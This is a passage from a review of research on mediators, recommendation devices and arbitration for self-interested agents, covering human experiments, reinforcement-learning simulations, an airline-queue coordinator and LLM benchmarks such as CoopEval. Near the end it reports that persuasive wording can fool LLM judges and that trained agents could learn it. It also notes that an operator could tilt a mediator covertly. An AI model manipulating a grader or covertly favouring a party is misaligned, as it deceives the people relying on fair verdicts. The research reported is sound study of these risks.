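The experiment also shows that bad advice can do harm. When the same device only made recommendations, two of its three draws included a recommendation that was against one player's interest. People reached the equilibrium in 74% of rounds with this advice and in 90% without any device.

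### People as designers

In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, by Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), 100 students chose the odds for devices that advised software agents, which followed advice only when it was in their own interest. For each of five games, a student coloured both halves of each of 24 balls, making each half red or blue. The program then drew a ball and gave each agent one half, whose colour was its recommended move.

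If the agents would reject any of the advice, the student earned nothing. Otherwise the student's pay depended on the average payoff of the worse-off agent, so the best design was both fair and efficient. Students had five attempts at each game. After a failed attempt, they saw an example of a ball that an agent had refused to follow.

| Game | Best device | Students who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | A coin toss between the two ways of sharing the prizes | 79% |
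| Matching Pennies (one agent wins if the moves match, the other if they differ) | All four pairs of moves with equal odds | 73% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both always defect | 37% |
| Chicken, first version | Equal thirds | 18% |
| Chicken, second version | Both yield half the time, and each insists alone a quarter of the time | 30% |

The Chicken results are better than they look. In the two versions, 93% and 96% of students found a device that the agents would obey, though their devices tended to recommend mutual yielding less often than they could have. A student who settled for a plain coin toss would have lost at most an eighth of the best payoff.

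Mistakes in the prisoner's dilemma cost much more. Mutual defection is the only advice that self-interested agents will follow, so the other 63 students earned nothing from any of their five attempts. Many kept recommending mutual cooperation, although they knew they were designing for selfish programs and saw those programs reject it. Anufriev and colleagues conclude that people find incentives hardest to reason about when they conflict with a cooperative outcome.

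The same team registered a follow-up, *Advice in Strategic Environments* (2025), which in effect tests for capture by paying one group of designers whatever the first agent earns. In Chicken, these designers earn the most from a device that always tells the first agent to insist and the second to yield. Such a rigged device is therefore easier to design than the best fair one, which fewer than a third of the students found.

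### From people to programs

The results that depend only on incentives should also apply to software. An agent that learns from its payoffs will stop following advice that costs it money, as people did with the generous device, and it will abandon a device if too many others ignore its advice. Programs may learn this sooner because they can play thousands of practice rounds, while these participants usually had about twenty.

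Software could partly resolve doubt about whether the other side will follow recommendations. A person can only guess what a stranger will do, but an agent can ask for an attestation that its rival runs a program that follows them. Cason and Sharma's results suggest that this would help a lot, while those of Aldama and colleagues suggest that it would do little for an agent that misunderstands the guarantee. An agent facing a human driver or an unknown program is in much the same position as the participants in these experiments.

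The losers' refusals are less likely to carry over to AI agents. A program that maximises its owner's payoff accepts 1 lira if the alternative is nothing, although a language model trained on human writing might not. The owner can still object. A company may withdraw its vans if they keep drawing the smaller prize, even though each van obeyed. The design experiment applies more directly, because people write the rules for many software mediators and could make the same mistakes as the students.

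These experiments provide much less evidence about dishonest operators. In the Chicken and Battle of the Sexes experiments, the experimenters ran the device, announced its true odds and had no stake in who won. The closest evidence comes from a 2017 experiment by Kurz and others, cited by Anbarcı and colleagues, in which one player had a better chance of receiving the favourable advice. This had little effect on whether people followed the advice. If that holds more widely, an operator could tilt the odds towards a favoured customer without making the others much less likely to follow its advice.

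## Simulations with learning algorithms

The people in these experiments usually played about twenty rounds, while a program can play hundreds of thousands. Even with that much practice, programs may not learn to share. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained groups of agents to compete for a single prize with no device to coordinate them. By the end of training, the agents were worse at taking turns than agents that moved at random.

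### Taking turns without a device

In the Honey-Jar Game, the agents play bear cubs gathered around one jar of honey. In each episode, they repeatedly choose whether to step towards the jar or stay put, and they can see how far the others have advanced. The episode ends when any agent reaches the jar. An agent that arrives alone gets a reward of 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The group therefore does best if its members take turns.

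The agents used Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a running estimate of what every move earns in every situation. An agent usually picks the move with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by moving at random, less often as training goes on. Unlike regret matching, independent Q-learning is not guaranteed even to lead joint play towards the set of correlated equilibria.

These agents shared well by a common measure called reward fairness, which is the lowest total payoff in the group divided by the highest. It often exceeded 0.9, although it fell to 0.64 in one group of three. But reward fairness leaves out agents that earned nothing, and the similar measure based on wins also ignores agents that are shut out altogether. Reward fairness also doesn't detect temporary monopolies. If three vans take turns having the loading bay to themselves for four months each, reward fairness is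 1, even though two vans are shut out at any given time.

Papadopoulos and colleagues compare the agents with perfect alternation, in which each of the n agents wins alone exactly once in any n consecutive episodes. They slide a window of n episodes along the record, score each window and average the scores. In their main measure, called CALT, a window's score is

(f/τ)² × Σ(n − Y) / (n(n − 1)),

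where f is the number of different agents that reached the jar during the window, τ is the total number of arrivals, and Y is the number of arrivals in a single episode. The sum runs over the window's episodes. The first factor falls when the same agents keep arriving, and the second falls when agents arrive together.

Perfect alternation scores 1. With three agents, each window scores (2/3)², or 0.44, if two alternate and the third never wins, and (1/3)², or 0.11, if one agent always wins. For n agents, multiplying the square root of the score by n therefore gives the number of agents that would produce the same score by alternating perfectly while the rest never won.

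| Agents | CALT after learning | CALT under random play | Equivalent alternating agents after learning | Equivalent under random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.359 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.047 | 0.147 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

These agents remembered who had won the previous episode. Their alternation scores were 34% below random play with two agents and 74% below it with five, although reward fairness with five agents was 0.96. Results on the other five alternation measures were similar, except that the group of ten scored slightly above random play on one.

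The alternation scores rose early in training, while the agents were still exploring, and fell as they settled into fixed behavior. An agent that holds back is rewarded only when its turn comes, perhaps many episodes later, and it has no information about whose turn it is. The failure to alternate may be specific to simple learners. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested one game with one exploration schedule, and they don't claim that better methods would also fail. A version with a neural network did no better in the one case they tried.

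In groups of three or more, an operator couldn't make selfish agents wait just by announcing whose turn it is. An agent that waits gets nothing, while one that arrives alongside the winner gets a small share, so advice to wait fails the obedience test within a single episode. A mediator that acts on an agent's behalf can make it wait, provided the agent has learned to delegate.

### Learning to delegate

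In 2021 McAleer and colleagues tested whether learning agents would delegate to two kinds of mediator. Their Pareto Mediator improves the delegators' payoffs without making any of them worse off, and the Punishing Mediator has delegators punish any agent that doesn't delegate. In the first simulations, simple trial-and-error learners played games with random payoffs. With two agents and two moves each, the total payoff under the Punishing Mediator could match that under the Pareto Mediator. It fell further below as the number of agents or moves grew, and in games with many moves very few agents delegated to the Punishing Mediator.

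If ten agents each delegate half the time while they are exploring, all ten delegate at once in only about one round in a thousand. In the other rounds, those that delegate to the Punishing Mediator may have to carry out punishments that lower their own payoffs, so they learn not to delegate to it.

The restaurant simulation used Yelp reviews from Massachusetts to estimate how much each diner would enjoy each of 300 restaurants, each with room for one to ten diners. When the estimates were exact, the Pareto Mediator did almost as well as a central planner that assigned everyone a restaurant. When McAleer and colleagues added private tastes that outweighed the estimates, the planner often sent people to restaurants they disliked. The Pareto Mediator then did much better than the planner because diners could opt out. It still did better than the Punishing Mediator and the game without a mediator.

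The last test was a longer game called Cleanup. Two agents collect apples beside a river, and the apples stop growing unless an agent spends time clearing waste from the water. At the start of each episode, an agent could hand over all its later moves to the mediator. Agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator 100% of the time, and both the average payoff and the worse-off agent's payoff were well above what they were without a mediator. With the Punishing Mediator, agents never learned to delegate, and the average payoff was about the same as without a mediator, but the worse-off agent earned much less.

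The comparison somewhat favours the Pareto Mediator. When some agents stayed out, the rival mediator did as much harm as it could, whereas a milder one could play an ordinary Nash equilibrium for those who delegated. Cleanup also had only two agents, so nobody could free-ride on a group of delegators. McAleer and colleagues had trained the mediator's cooperative behaviour in advance, so the agents only had to learn that it was worth accepting.

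### Training the mediator too

In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), the mediator learns its rule while the agents learn whether to delegate. The agents and the mediator are neural networks that adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. The mediator also learns to estimate V(i, C), the total reward agent i can expect from now on if the set C of agents delegates.

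The simplest version, the Naive mediator, maximises the sum of V(i, C) over the agents in C. It may therefore sacrifice one agent for the good of the others, or let outsiders exploit the group. To prevent this, the Constrained mediator must also satisfy two conditions:

- for an agent in C, average V(i, C) ≥ average V(i, C without i);
- for an agent outside C, average V(i, C with i) ≥ average V(i, C).

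The averages are over the groups that form as the agents learn. Under the first condition, delegators do at least as well as they would by leaving. Under the second, outsiders do no better than they would by joining. The training method gives each condition a weight, which grows while the condition fails and shrinks when there is room to spare. When the mediator chooses a move for agent i, it in effect maximises

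Σ r(j) over delegators + λ(i) · r(i) − Σ μ(j) · r(j) over outsiders,

where r is reward and λ and μ are the weights. The last term makes the mediator cooperate less when some agents stay out.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the Naive mediator was enough to produce cooperation. Without a mediator, agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With it, each agent delegated about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate when both agents delegated (98% of the time) and to defect when only one did (99%), which is the rule recommended in theory.

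Free-riding appeared once there were three agents. In this game, every unit an agent contributes produces 2, which the three agents share equally. The Naive mediator contributed for any two agents that delegated. Each of them gained 1/3, while the third gained 4/3 by staying out and would have gained only 1 by joining. The best solution is to contribute only 75% of the time when two agents delegate, so that the outsider expects 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 and gains nothing by staying out. The Constrained mediator came close to this, learning to contribute 77% of the time.

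| Agents | Reward without a mediator | With the Naive mediator | With the Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Rewards run from 0 to 1. In the two larger groups, each contributor gets back only a fifth of its contribution, so delegators gain only if more than five of them contribute. The Naive mediator probably failed because too few agents ever delegated at once. The Constrained mediator's rule falls between the two available to the ten companies with a shared road. The mediator keeps cooperating when one agent refuses, but withholds enough to make refusing unattractive.

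Another game tested whether the mediator would exploit one of its own delegators. It is a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but the second agent can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first agent 5 and the second 0. The Naive mediator usually chose the sacrifice, so the second agent stopped delegating. The Constrained mediator chose cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40% of the time, and both agents delegated at least 98% of the time.

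Ivanov and colleagues call such a mediator fair because every delegator gets at least what it would get alone, which is a low bar. When both agents delegate, this mix gives the first agent about 3.2 on average and the second about 1.2, barely more than mutual defection would give it. A mediator that maximises the total needs to give the second agent only enough to keep it delegating.

Longer commitments also helped. In a dilemma with two steps, the first agent loses 1 from cooperation in the first step and gains 2 in the second. When agents could decide at each step, the first agent delegated 1% of the time in the first step. When they had to delegate for both steps or neither, it delegated 99% of the time. In a ten-turn contribution game with three agents, the Constrained mediator raised the reward to 0.48 when agents could leave after any turn and to 0.99 when they committed for the whole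 game. But an agent that makes a long commitment can't leave partway through if the mediator treats it badly.

### Later designs

Later work has given the third party less power. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) uses a mediator that decides only who leads each round. In Battle of the Sexes, the leader picks the outcome it prefers and the follower matches that choice, so alternating the leader equalises their payoffs. In longer games, strict alternation can break down near the end, because the last leader has nothing to gain by being considerate. The mediator therefore tracks past rewards and can let considerate leaders lead again. It learns to maximise the payoff of the worse-off agent, and in the simulations it produced fairer results than the alternatives. These results depend on followers that respond only to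 the current round and never hold out for a better deal.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, use no mediator. Each agent proposes its own next move, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, the proposed moves become binding; otherwise, each agent chooses freely. An agent learns partly by estimating how its proposal will affect the others' willingness to commit. Zhu and colleagues report higher rewards than with Ivanov and colleagues' method, which they criticise for relying on an altruistic third party. Their agents still need something to enforce the commitments, which the game itself does in the simulations. A single refusal also cancels the whole plan, which could be a serious problem in large groups. More recently, Tewolde and colleagues have asked language models to design mediators for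 themselves.

### Advising airlines in a departure queue

At a busy airport, a virtual queue lets aircraft wait at their gates instead of on the taxiway with their engines running. A coordinator decides how many aircraft each airline may release, and the airline chooses which ones. *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) simulates a coordinator that also recommends particular aircraft. Airlines are free to ignore the advice and have a reason to, because they care more about delays to their larger aircraft, while the coordinator counts all aircraft equally.

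Every four minutes, the coordinator uses a linear program to find the correlated equilibrium with the lowest expected total delay. To check whether airlines will obey, it needs to know their costs, which it can only estimate. Let G be its estimate of what an airline would save by ignoring a recommendation. The true saving is G + η, where η is a random error with standard deviation σ. The chance constraint requires

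P(G + η ≤ 0) ≥ α,

where α is the confidence level that the coordinator has chosen. If the errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, this is equivalent to

G + q(α) · σ ≤ 0,

where q(α) is 0 for 50% confidence, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. At 90% confidence, the coordinator therefore makes a recommendation only if it estimates that ignoring it would cost the airline at least 1.28σ. The condition is still linear in the probabilities of the joint moves, so a linear program can still find the best equilibrium.

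The same test ranks the devices for the loading bay. Suppose the operator's estimate of what a van gains by disobeying has a standard deviation of 1. After a coin toss, a van loses 2 by disobeying if it won and 3 if it lost, so the operator can be at least 97.7% confident that each van will obey. With the equal-thirds device, a van told to yield loses only 0.5 by disobeying, and confidence drops to 69%. With the device that ranks best in theory, a van told to yield loses nothing by disobeying, and confidence is 50%. An operator that wanted 90% confidence would therefore choose the coin toss over both private devices.

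The confidence level applies to one airline at a time. If six airlines each had exactly a 90% chance of obeying, and their errors were independent, all six would obey only 53% of the time. Simulated compliance was much higher because most recommendations leave more margin than the minimum.

At busy times the linear program becomes too large, and the full calculation exceeded the four-minute limit at nine aircraft. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) uses a shortcut that considers only Nash equilibria without randomisation that pass the chance constraint, and draws from a mixture of them. The shortcut stayed within the limit with 14 aircraft, or about 210 an hour, more than twice the departure rate of Atlanta's airport. Delays were slightly longer than with the full calculation. Because the shortcut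 mixes only Nash equilibria, the coordinator wouldn't need to keep the advice private.

Im and colleagues simulated about an hour of traffic at an airport with two runways and five airlines. The recommendations reduced accumulated delay costs by 6.0% to 7.4% compared with releasing aircraft in order of scheduled departure, or by 7.1% to 8.9% when the coordinator knew the airlines' costs exactly. In separate tests with six airlines and 90% confidence, airlines almost never disobeyed when the coordinator used the shortcut with the chance constraint. When the coordinator ignored its uncertainty, at least one airline disobeyed in 10% to 20% of trials.

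High compliance did not always mean shorter delays. When errors were very large, ignoring the uncertainty sometimes gave better results, because the chance constraint had ruled out some of the most efficient plans. *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports the same trade-off in a simulation of three aircraft queues sharing two landing sites. Intermediate confidence levels reduced actual costs by 30% to 35% compared with ignoring the uncertainty, but costs rose again when the coordinator required near-certainty.

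Better information can relax this trade-off, and the same work gives a way to choose what to investigate. For each obedience condition, the coordinator should multiply its uncertainty about the airline's costs by how much the condition limits the overall result and by how often the coordinator makes the related recommendation. It gains most by investigating the conditions with the highest products. Removing the uncertainty from five conditions chosen this way lowered the planned cost by up to about 4.5%.

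The simulated airlines do not learn, and they plan no more than four minutes ahead. A real airline might ignore advice today to mislead the coordinator about its costs and get better advice tomorrow. The coordinator also minimises the total delay without considering how the airlines share it, so one airline could repeatedly wait for the others.

### Honest operators and known payoffs

Simulations can test whether agents that start knowing nothing will find the good equilibria that theory describes. For example, universal delegation is an equilibrium under the Punishing Mediator's rule, but the agents in Cleanup never reached it. Simulations can also reveal free-riding and slow calculations before anyone depends on a device. They cannot show that real companies have the payoffs the researchers wrote into the program.

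All the operators in these simulations follow their stated rules and try to help the group, because the researchers gave them that goal. An operator could probably use the method of Ivanov and colleagues just as effectively to favour one agent, by giving that agent's rewards extra weight. Under the two conditions, the other agents would still get enough to keep delegating, so their continued use of the mediator would not reveal the favouritism.

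The mediators that Ivanov and colleagues trained also learned from the agents' true rewards, whereas a real operator would often have to rely on what companies told it. The restaurant simulation hid some of the diners' tastes, and the airline simulations added errors to the coordinator's estimates, but nobody lied in either. Errors that average zero tend to cancel out over many rounds, while a company that reports its own costs can push the estimate in its favour every time.

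## Experiments with language models: delegating to a mediator

The learning agents in those simulations had to find out by trial and error whether a mediator was worth using. A language model can read the mediator's rule and work out its best move before playing. The CoopEval benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues tests whether models do this and also has them write the rule.

### The games and the agents

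The benchmark used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. Each model was told to maximise its own points. The prompts left out the game's name and labelled the moves with codes such as A0 and A1, so a model couldn't simply recall a textbook answer. Because models are poor at acting randomly, each one gave a probability for every move, and a program used those probabilities to pick the move at random.

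One of the four games is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. In the public goods game, three agents each keep or contribute 1 unit. The program multiplies the total contributions by 1.5 and splits the result equally among the three, so each contributor gets back half of its own contribution.

In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each agent gets that amount. Otherwise, the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, each gets 5, but an agent that names 4 when the other names 5 gets 6. If both keep undercutting each other, they end up with 2 each.

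In the trust game, an investor and a partner choose at the same time. If the investor hands over its money and the partner shares the returns, both get 10. If the partner keeps everything instead, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

The models played each game without any mechanism and with several different ones. Under repetition, agents had an 80% chance of meeting the same partner again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. A fuller version of reputation also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under contracts, they could agree on payments tied to their moves. Under mediation, they proposed and voted on mediators before deciding whether to delegate. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination three times and collected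 more than 50,000 decisions.

### How much each mechanism helped

To compare games with different payoffs, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what agents get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 1 from mutual defection and 2 from mutual cooperation, so agents with a mediator, who averaged 1.83, scored 0.83. The table uses this scale for every game.

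| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
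| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts came first overall, but almost all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game, which has three agents. In the three games with two agents, mediation averages 0.77 and contracts 0.78. Mediation is harder with a third agent because a sound mediator contributes only if all three delegate, so one unreliable model worsens the result for the other two.

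Under mediation, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87, GPT-5.2 scored 0.76, Qwen scored 0.58, and GPT-4o scored 0.24.

### What selection among models adds

The last column of the table shows what happens if owners gradually switch to the models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies with higher payoffs spread. Each model starts with a sixth of the population. At every step its share changes according to

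new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × payoff),

where the payoff is its average against the current population. The program then rescales the shares to add up to one, and repeats this 1,000 times.

In the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator, Claude initially averages 2.08 and GPT-4o 1.31. As a result, GPT-4o's share falls by 7.5% relative to Claude's in the first step. If the gap between their averages stayed the same, GPT-4o's relative share would halve about every nine steps. The average reaches 1.000 because the models that remain at the end delegate to mediators that cooperate for them.

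No model learns anything in this process. The score of 1.000 applies to a market in which owners can see what each model earns and drop the ones that do badly, and it depends on the pool having included some good delegators. Without a mechanism, selection instead lowered the average from 0.072 to 0.021, because the other models exploited GPT-4o, the only one that often cooperated, until it died out.

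### The mediators that models proposed

A CoopEval mediator chooses a move based only on how many agents have delegated, and plays that move for all of them. With two agents, its rule therefore specifies one move for when a single agent delegates and one for when both do. One example in the benchmark's prompts defects for a lone delegator and cooperates if both delegate, which is the rule theory recommends for the prisoner's dilemma.

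Another example mediator cooperates in both cases. Delegating to it is the same as cooperating without a mediator, so a self-interested agent will always defect.

This mistake is easier to make in the other games. In the public goods game, a mediator might contribute for two delegators when the third agent stays out, as Ivanov and colleagues' Naive mediator did. The outsider then gets 2 and would get only 1.5 by joining. In the traveller's dilemma, if the mediator names 5 for a lone delegator, the other agent can stay out and name 4 to get 6 instead of 5. If the mediator names 2 instead, the outsider can get no more than 2.

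Delegating was a Nash equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and about 22 percentage points less often in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o often proposed faulty mediators in both of these harder games. Qwen often did so in the traveller's dilemma, and GPT-5.2 in the public goods game.

Voting limited the damage from poor designs, since a group needs only one good one. In most combinations of game and mechanism (mediator or contract), at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Mediators in the public goods game were one of two exceptions.

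GPT-4o and Qwen did not delegate consistently, even with a good mediator in place. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as the dominant choice in its written reasoning, yet still gave other moves some probability in order to "stay unpredictable". Doing so only loses points in this game, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit a predictable player. If an agent delegates 70% of the time and defects otherwise, it and a delegating partner each lose 0.3 points on average.

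The reasons models gave for their decisions mostly concerned their own payoffs and what the other agents would rationally do. Cooperation under these mechanisms therefore doesn't seem to depend on the models being kind, which matters if their owners later train them to be more competitive.

### Why contracts did well

A contract in CoopEval attaches a payment to each move and takes effect only if every agent signs. Suppose an agent that defects in the prisoner's dilemma must pay 2 to the other agent. Against a cooperating partner, defecting yields 3 − 2 = 1 and cooperating yields 2. Against a defecting partner, defecting yields 1, because the two payments cancel out, and cooperating yields 0 + 2 = 2. Once both have signed, each agent does best to cooperate whatever it expects the other to do. Cooperation was at least weakly dominant under 81% of the contracts proposed in the prisoner's dilemma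 and 94% of those proposed in the public goods game.

These payments require money or something like it, and someone to collect it. They can also make the results uneven. The Gemini model without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, on a scale where universal cooperation scores 1, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude's average payoff was 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had kept their money. That average varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. Under mediation, Claude did as well as Gemini.

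Contracts may also look better in CoopEval because the ones it tests are simple. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models negotiated as customers and suppliers in richer settings and accepted deals that left them worse off 15.1% of the time. In one highly random environment, only three of nine pairings of models reached deals that benefited both sides.

### Why reputation did badly

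Models made poor use of reputation records, which in theory should also support cooperation. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Showing them more of the record lowered the average further, from 0.321 to 0.227.

Tewolde suggests that agents can see what some mechanisms change more easily than others. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With a reputation record, the agent has to infer how its partner will behave and what future partners will think of its move.

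The ranking changes in a game without a temptation to defect. In the stag hunt, two agents get 5 each if both go for the stag, but an agent that expects its partner to take the safer option should do the same. The average payoff was 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation and 4.79 with repetition. The two versions of reputation did best, at 4.89 and 4.96. Agents in this game only need to know what to expect from each other, and a record of past behavior seems to be enough for that. A mediator adds more in games where agents would otherwise exploit that knowledge.

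### How far the results carry

All these games have two or three agents, at most four moves, and exact payoffs given in the prompt. The companies at the loading bay would first have to estimate what each outcome was worth to the other side. The researchers' program also carried out the winning rule exactly as written, so no model had to decide whether to trust an operator. A model that delegates under these conditions might delegate just as readily to a dishonest mediator.

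With three runs per combination, the results for any single pairing are noisy, but the averages over many pairings are more reliable. Newer models have since replaced all six. They will probably delegate at least as well as the better four did, but may also be better at finding flaws in a rival's proposal.

Tewolde stresses that the benchmark compares particular versions of each mechanism. Mediation might have done worse without the vote, and reputation might have done better if the agents had first agreed on how to interpret a record. The team is now studying whether stronger agents exploit weaker ones under these mechanisms, and how the mechanisms hold up against deceptive agents.

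### A language model as the mediator

The mediators in CoopEval are short tables, so applying one takes no judgment once the group has chosen it. When agents negotiate in ordinary language, a model can act as the mediator. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two model agents traded two resources, either by negotiating for up to eight turns or through a mediator. The mediator was a third copy of the same model, instructed to maximise the two agents' total gains. It proposed a trade, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it.

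When the mediator knew exactly what each resource was worth to each agent, it came close to the highest possible total value. When it had little or only rough information, the agents did better by talking directly, because they could learn from each other's offers while the mediator had to guess. A dispatch operator that knew nothing about the vans' loads would be in the same position. Asking the agents would mean dealing with their reasons to lie, a problem this experiment avoided by supplying the values to the mediator.

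In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated mediation in 330 real civil disputes from a Chinese court database. Language models played the parties, with bargaining styles that ranged from competitive to accommodating. Another model acted as mediator. It heard the parties' claims, received the facts of the case, proposed a settlement and led the bargaining. Legal experts compared simulated and human mediation in 20 disputes and usually found no difference in quality. They preferred the model's preliminary solutions in half the cases and the human's in a tenth. For awareness of fairness, they preferred the human in a quarter of cases and the model in a tenth.

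These experts judged how realistic and competent the mediation looked. Their ratings don't measure whether real parties would have accepted the settlements, since the simulated parties had nothing at stake. A model also scored how far the parties had converged and how likely they were to end up in court.

Experiments with people give some indirect evidence. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had people play a seller in an angry dispute with a buyer played by GPT-4o. Mediators based on GPT-5 reduced negative emotion more and suggested more trade-offs than novice human mediators did, but the evidence that this led to better deals was weak. Finding trade-offs has an obvious counterpart in a dispute between two dispatch programs, though calming an angry seller does not. The mediators in this experiment could also see both sides' priorities,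 so they had much better information than most operators would have.

### A language model as the judge

Sometimes the parties will not agree, and a judge has to choose between them. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) had models decide 259 disputes from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Holders of a token called UMA had made the official decisions by vote. GPT-4o with web search agreed with the vote in 71% of cases, and most of the other models agreed more often. Agreement with the vote is a rough measure of accuracy, because the voters can be wrong.

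*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how much a verdict depends on who argues the case. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed. Twenty model configurations, some similar to the advocates, then decided the cases. Each advocate argued each side equally often on average, so it should have won about half the time if the verdict depended only on the case.

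The stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge, and the strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to 90% of the time. Some of this advantage is desirable, because a good judge should listen to good arguments. But giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case barely reduced the advantage, which suggests that presentation mattered as well as content. A van company with a better language model could therefore win more disputes on the same facts.

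The order of the arguments also affected the verdict. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% with GPT-5.1, 16% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58% with the small model GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting. Some of these reversals are ordinary randomness. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual verdict about 90% of the time, so two runs would often have differed anyway. Claude gave its usual verdict at least 95% of the time, so most of its reversals probably came from the change in order.

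GPT-5-nano on that setting was also among the judges least affected by the quality of the advocate. It seemed to ignore the arguments. An operator should therefore check that a model responds to relevant facts before treating its resistance to persuasion as a sign of fairness.

Suttle and Lillis also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, decide a case without hearing arguments, then showed it an argument for the other side. It changed its verdict 55% of the time when the conversation included its earlier decision, and 11% of the time when it saw the argument without that decision. If only the losing company could appeal, it might win simply by appealing. A fresh copy of the model should hear both sides instead.

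### Asking twice, and who made the judge

An operator can detect order effects by asking for each verdict twice, with the parties in opposite order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs of answers with a known better answer. The first verdict was right 60% to 69% of the time when the second verdict agreed with it, and 47% to 51% of the time when the second differed, which is about as often as a coin toss would be. The operator could settle cases where the verdict changes with a coin toss that both companies can check.

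Order effects persist in more capable models. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell original machine-learning research from a version with a planted flaw, and many were right when the two versions appeared in one order but not the other. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest order effects. In the cases it got right in only one order, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could usually find the flaw, but the order affected whether it did.

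Asking a judge twice, with the answers in both orders, does not remove its favouritism towards its own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used this method with models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judging one another's answers. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges, with an average of 6.7. At the loading bay, where winning is worth 6 more than losing, a 6.7-point advantage would be worth about 0.4 per dispute.

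Familiarity seems to explain part of the favouritism. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per word, and controlling for this reduced the measured favouritism by 61%. The models in this experiment are fairly old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored how well models handled customer complaints, and each favoured its own family most. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, weaker for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and much smaller for GPT-5.

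Two companies could avoid this by choosing a judge from a family that neither of them uses, or a panel with equal numbers from each side's family. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of results compared with a balanced panel. Companies would need to disclose which models their agents use, and a company that concealed its model could gain an advantage.

Agents can also manipulate judges deliberately. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to flawed solutions without changing their content. Every model it examined was vulnerable. The added language could reverse a correct ranking when a judge compared two solutions, and combining several techniques made the effect stronger. An agent trained to win disputes could learn such wording without anyone intending it. An operator can reduce the risk by accepting claims only on a fixed form,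 with fields for the deadline and the type of cargo but no space for free-form argument.

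## Experiments with language models: coin flips and taking turns

When a language model's verdict changes with the order of the arguments, an operator can settle the case with a coin toss. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether six recent models could do the tossing themselves and found that none could do it reliably without help.

### A language model is a poor coin

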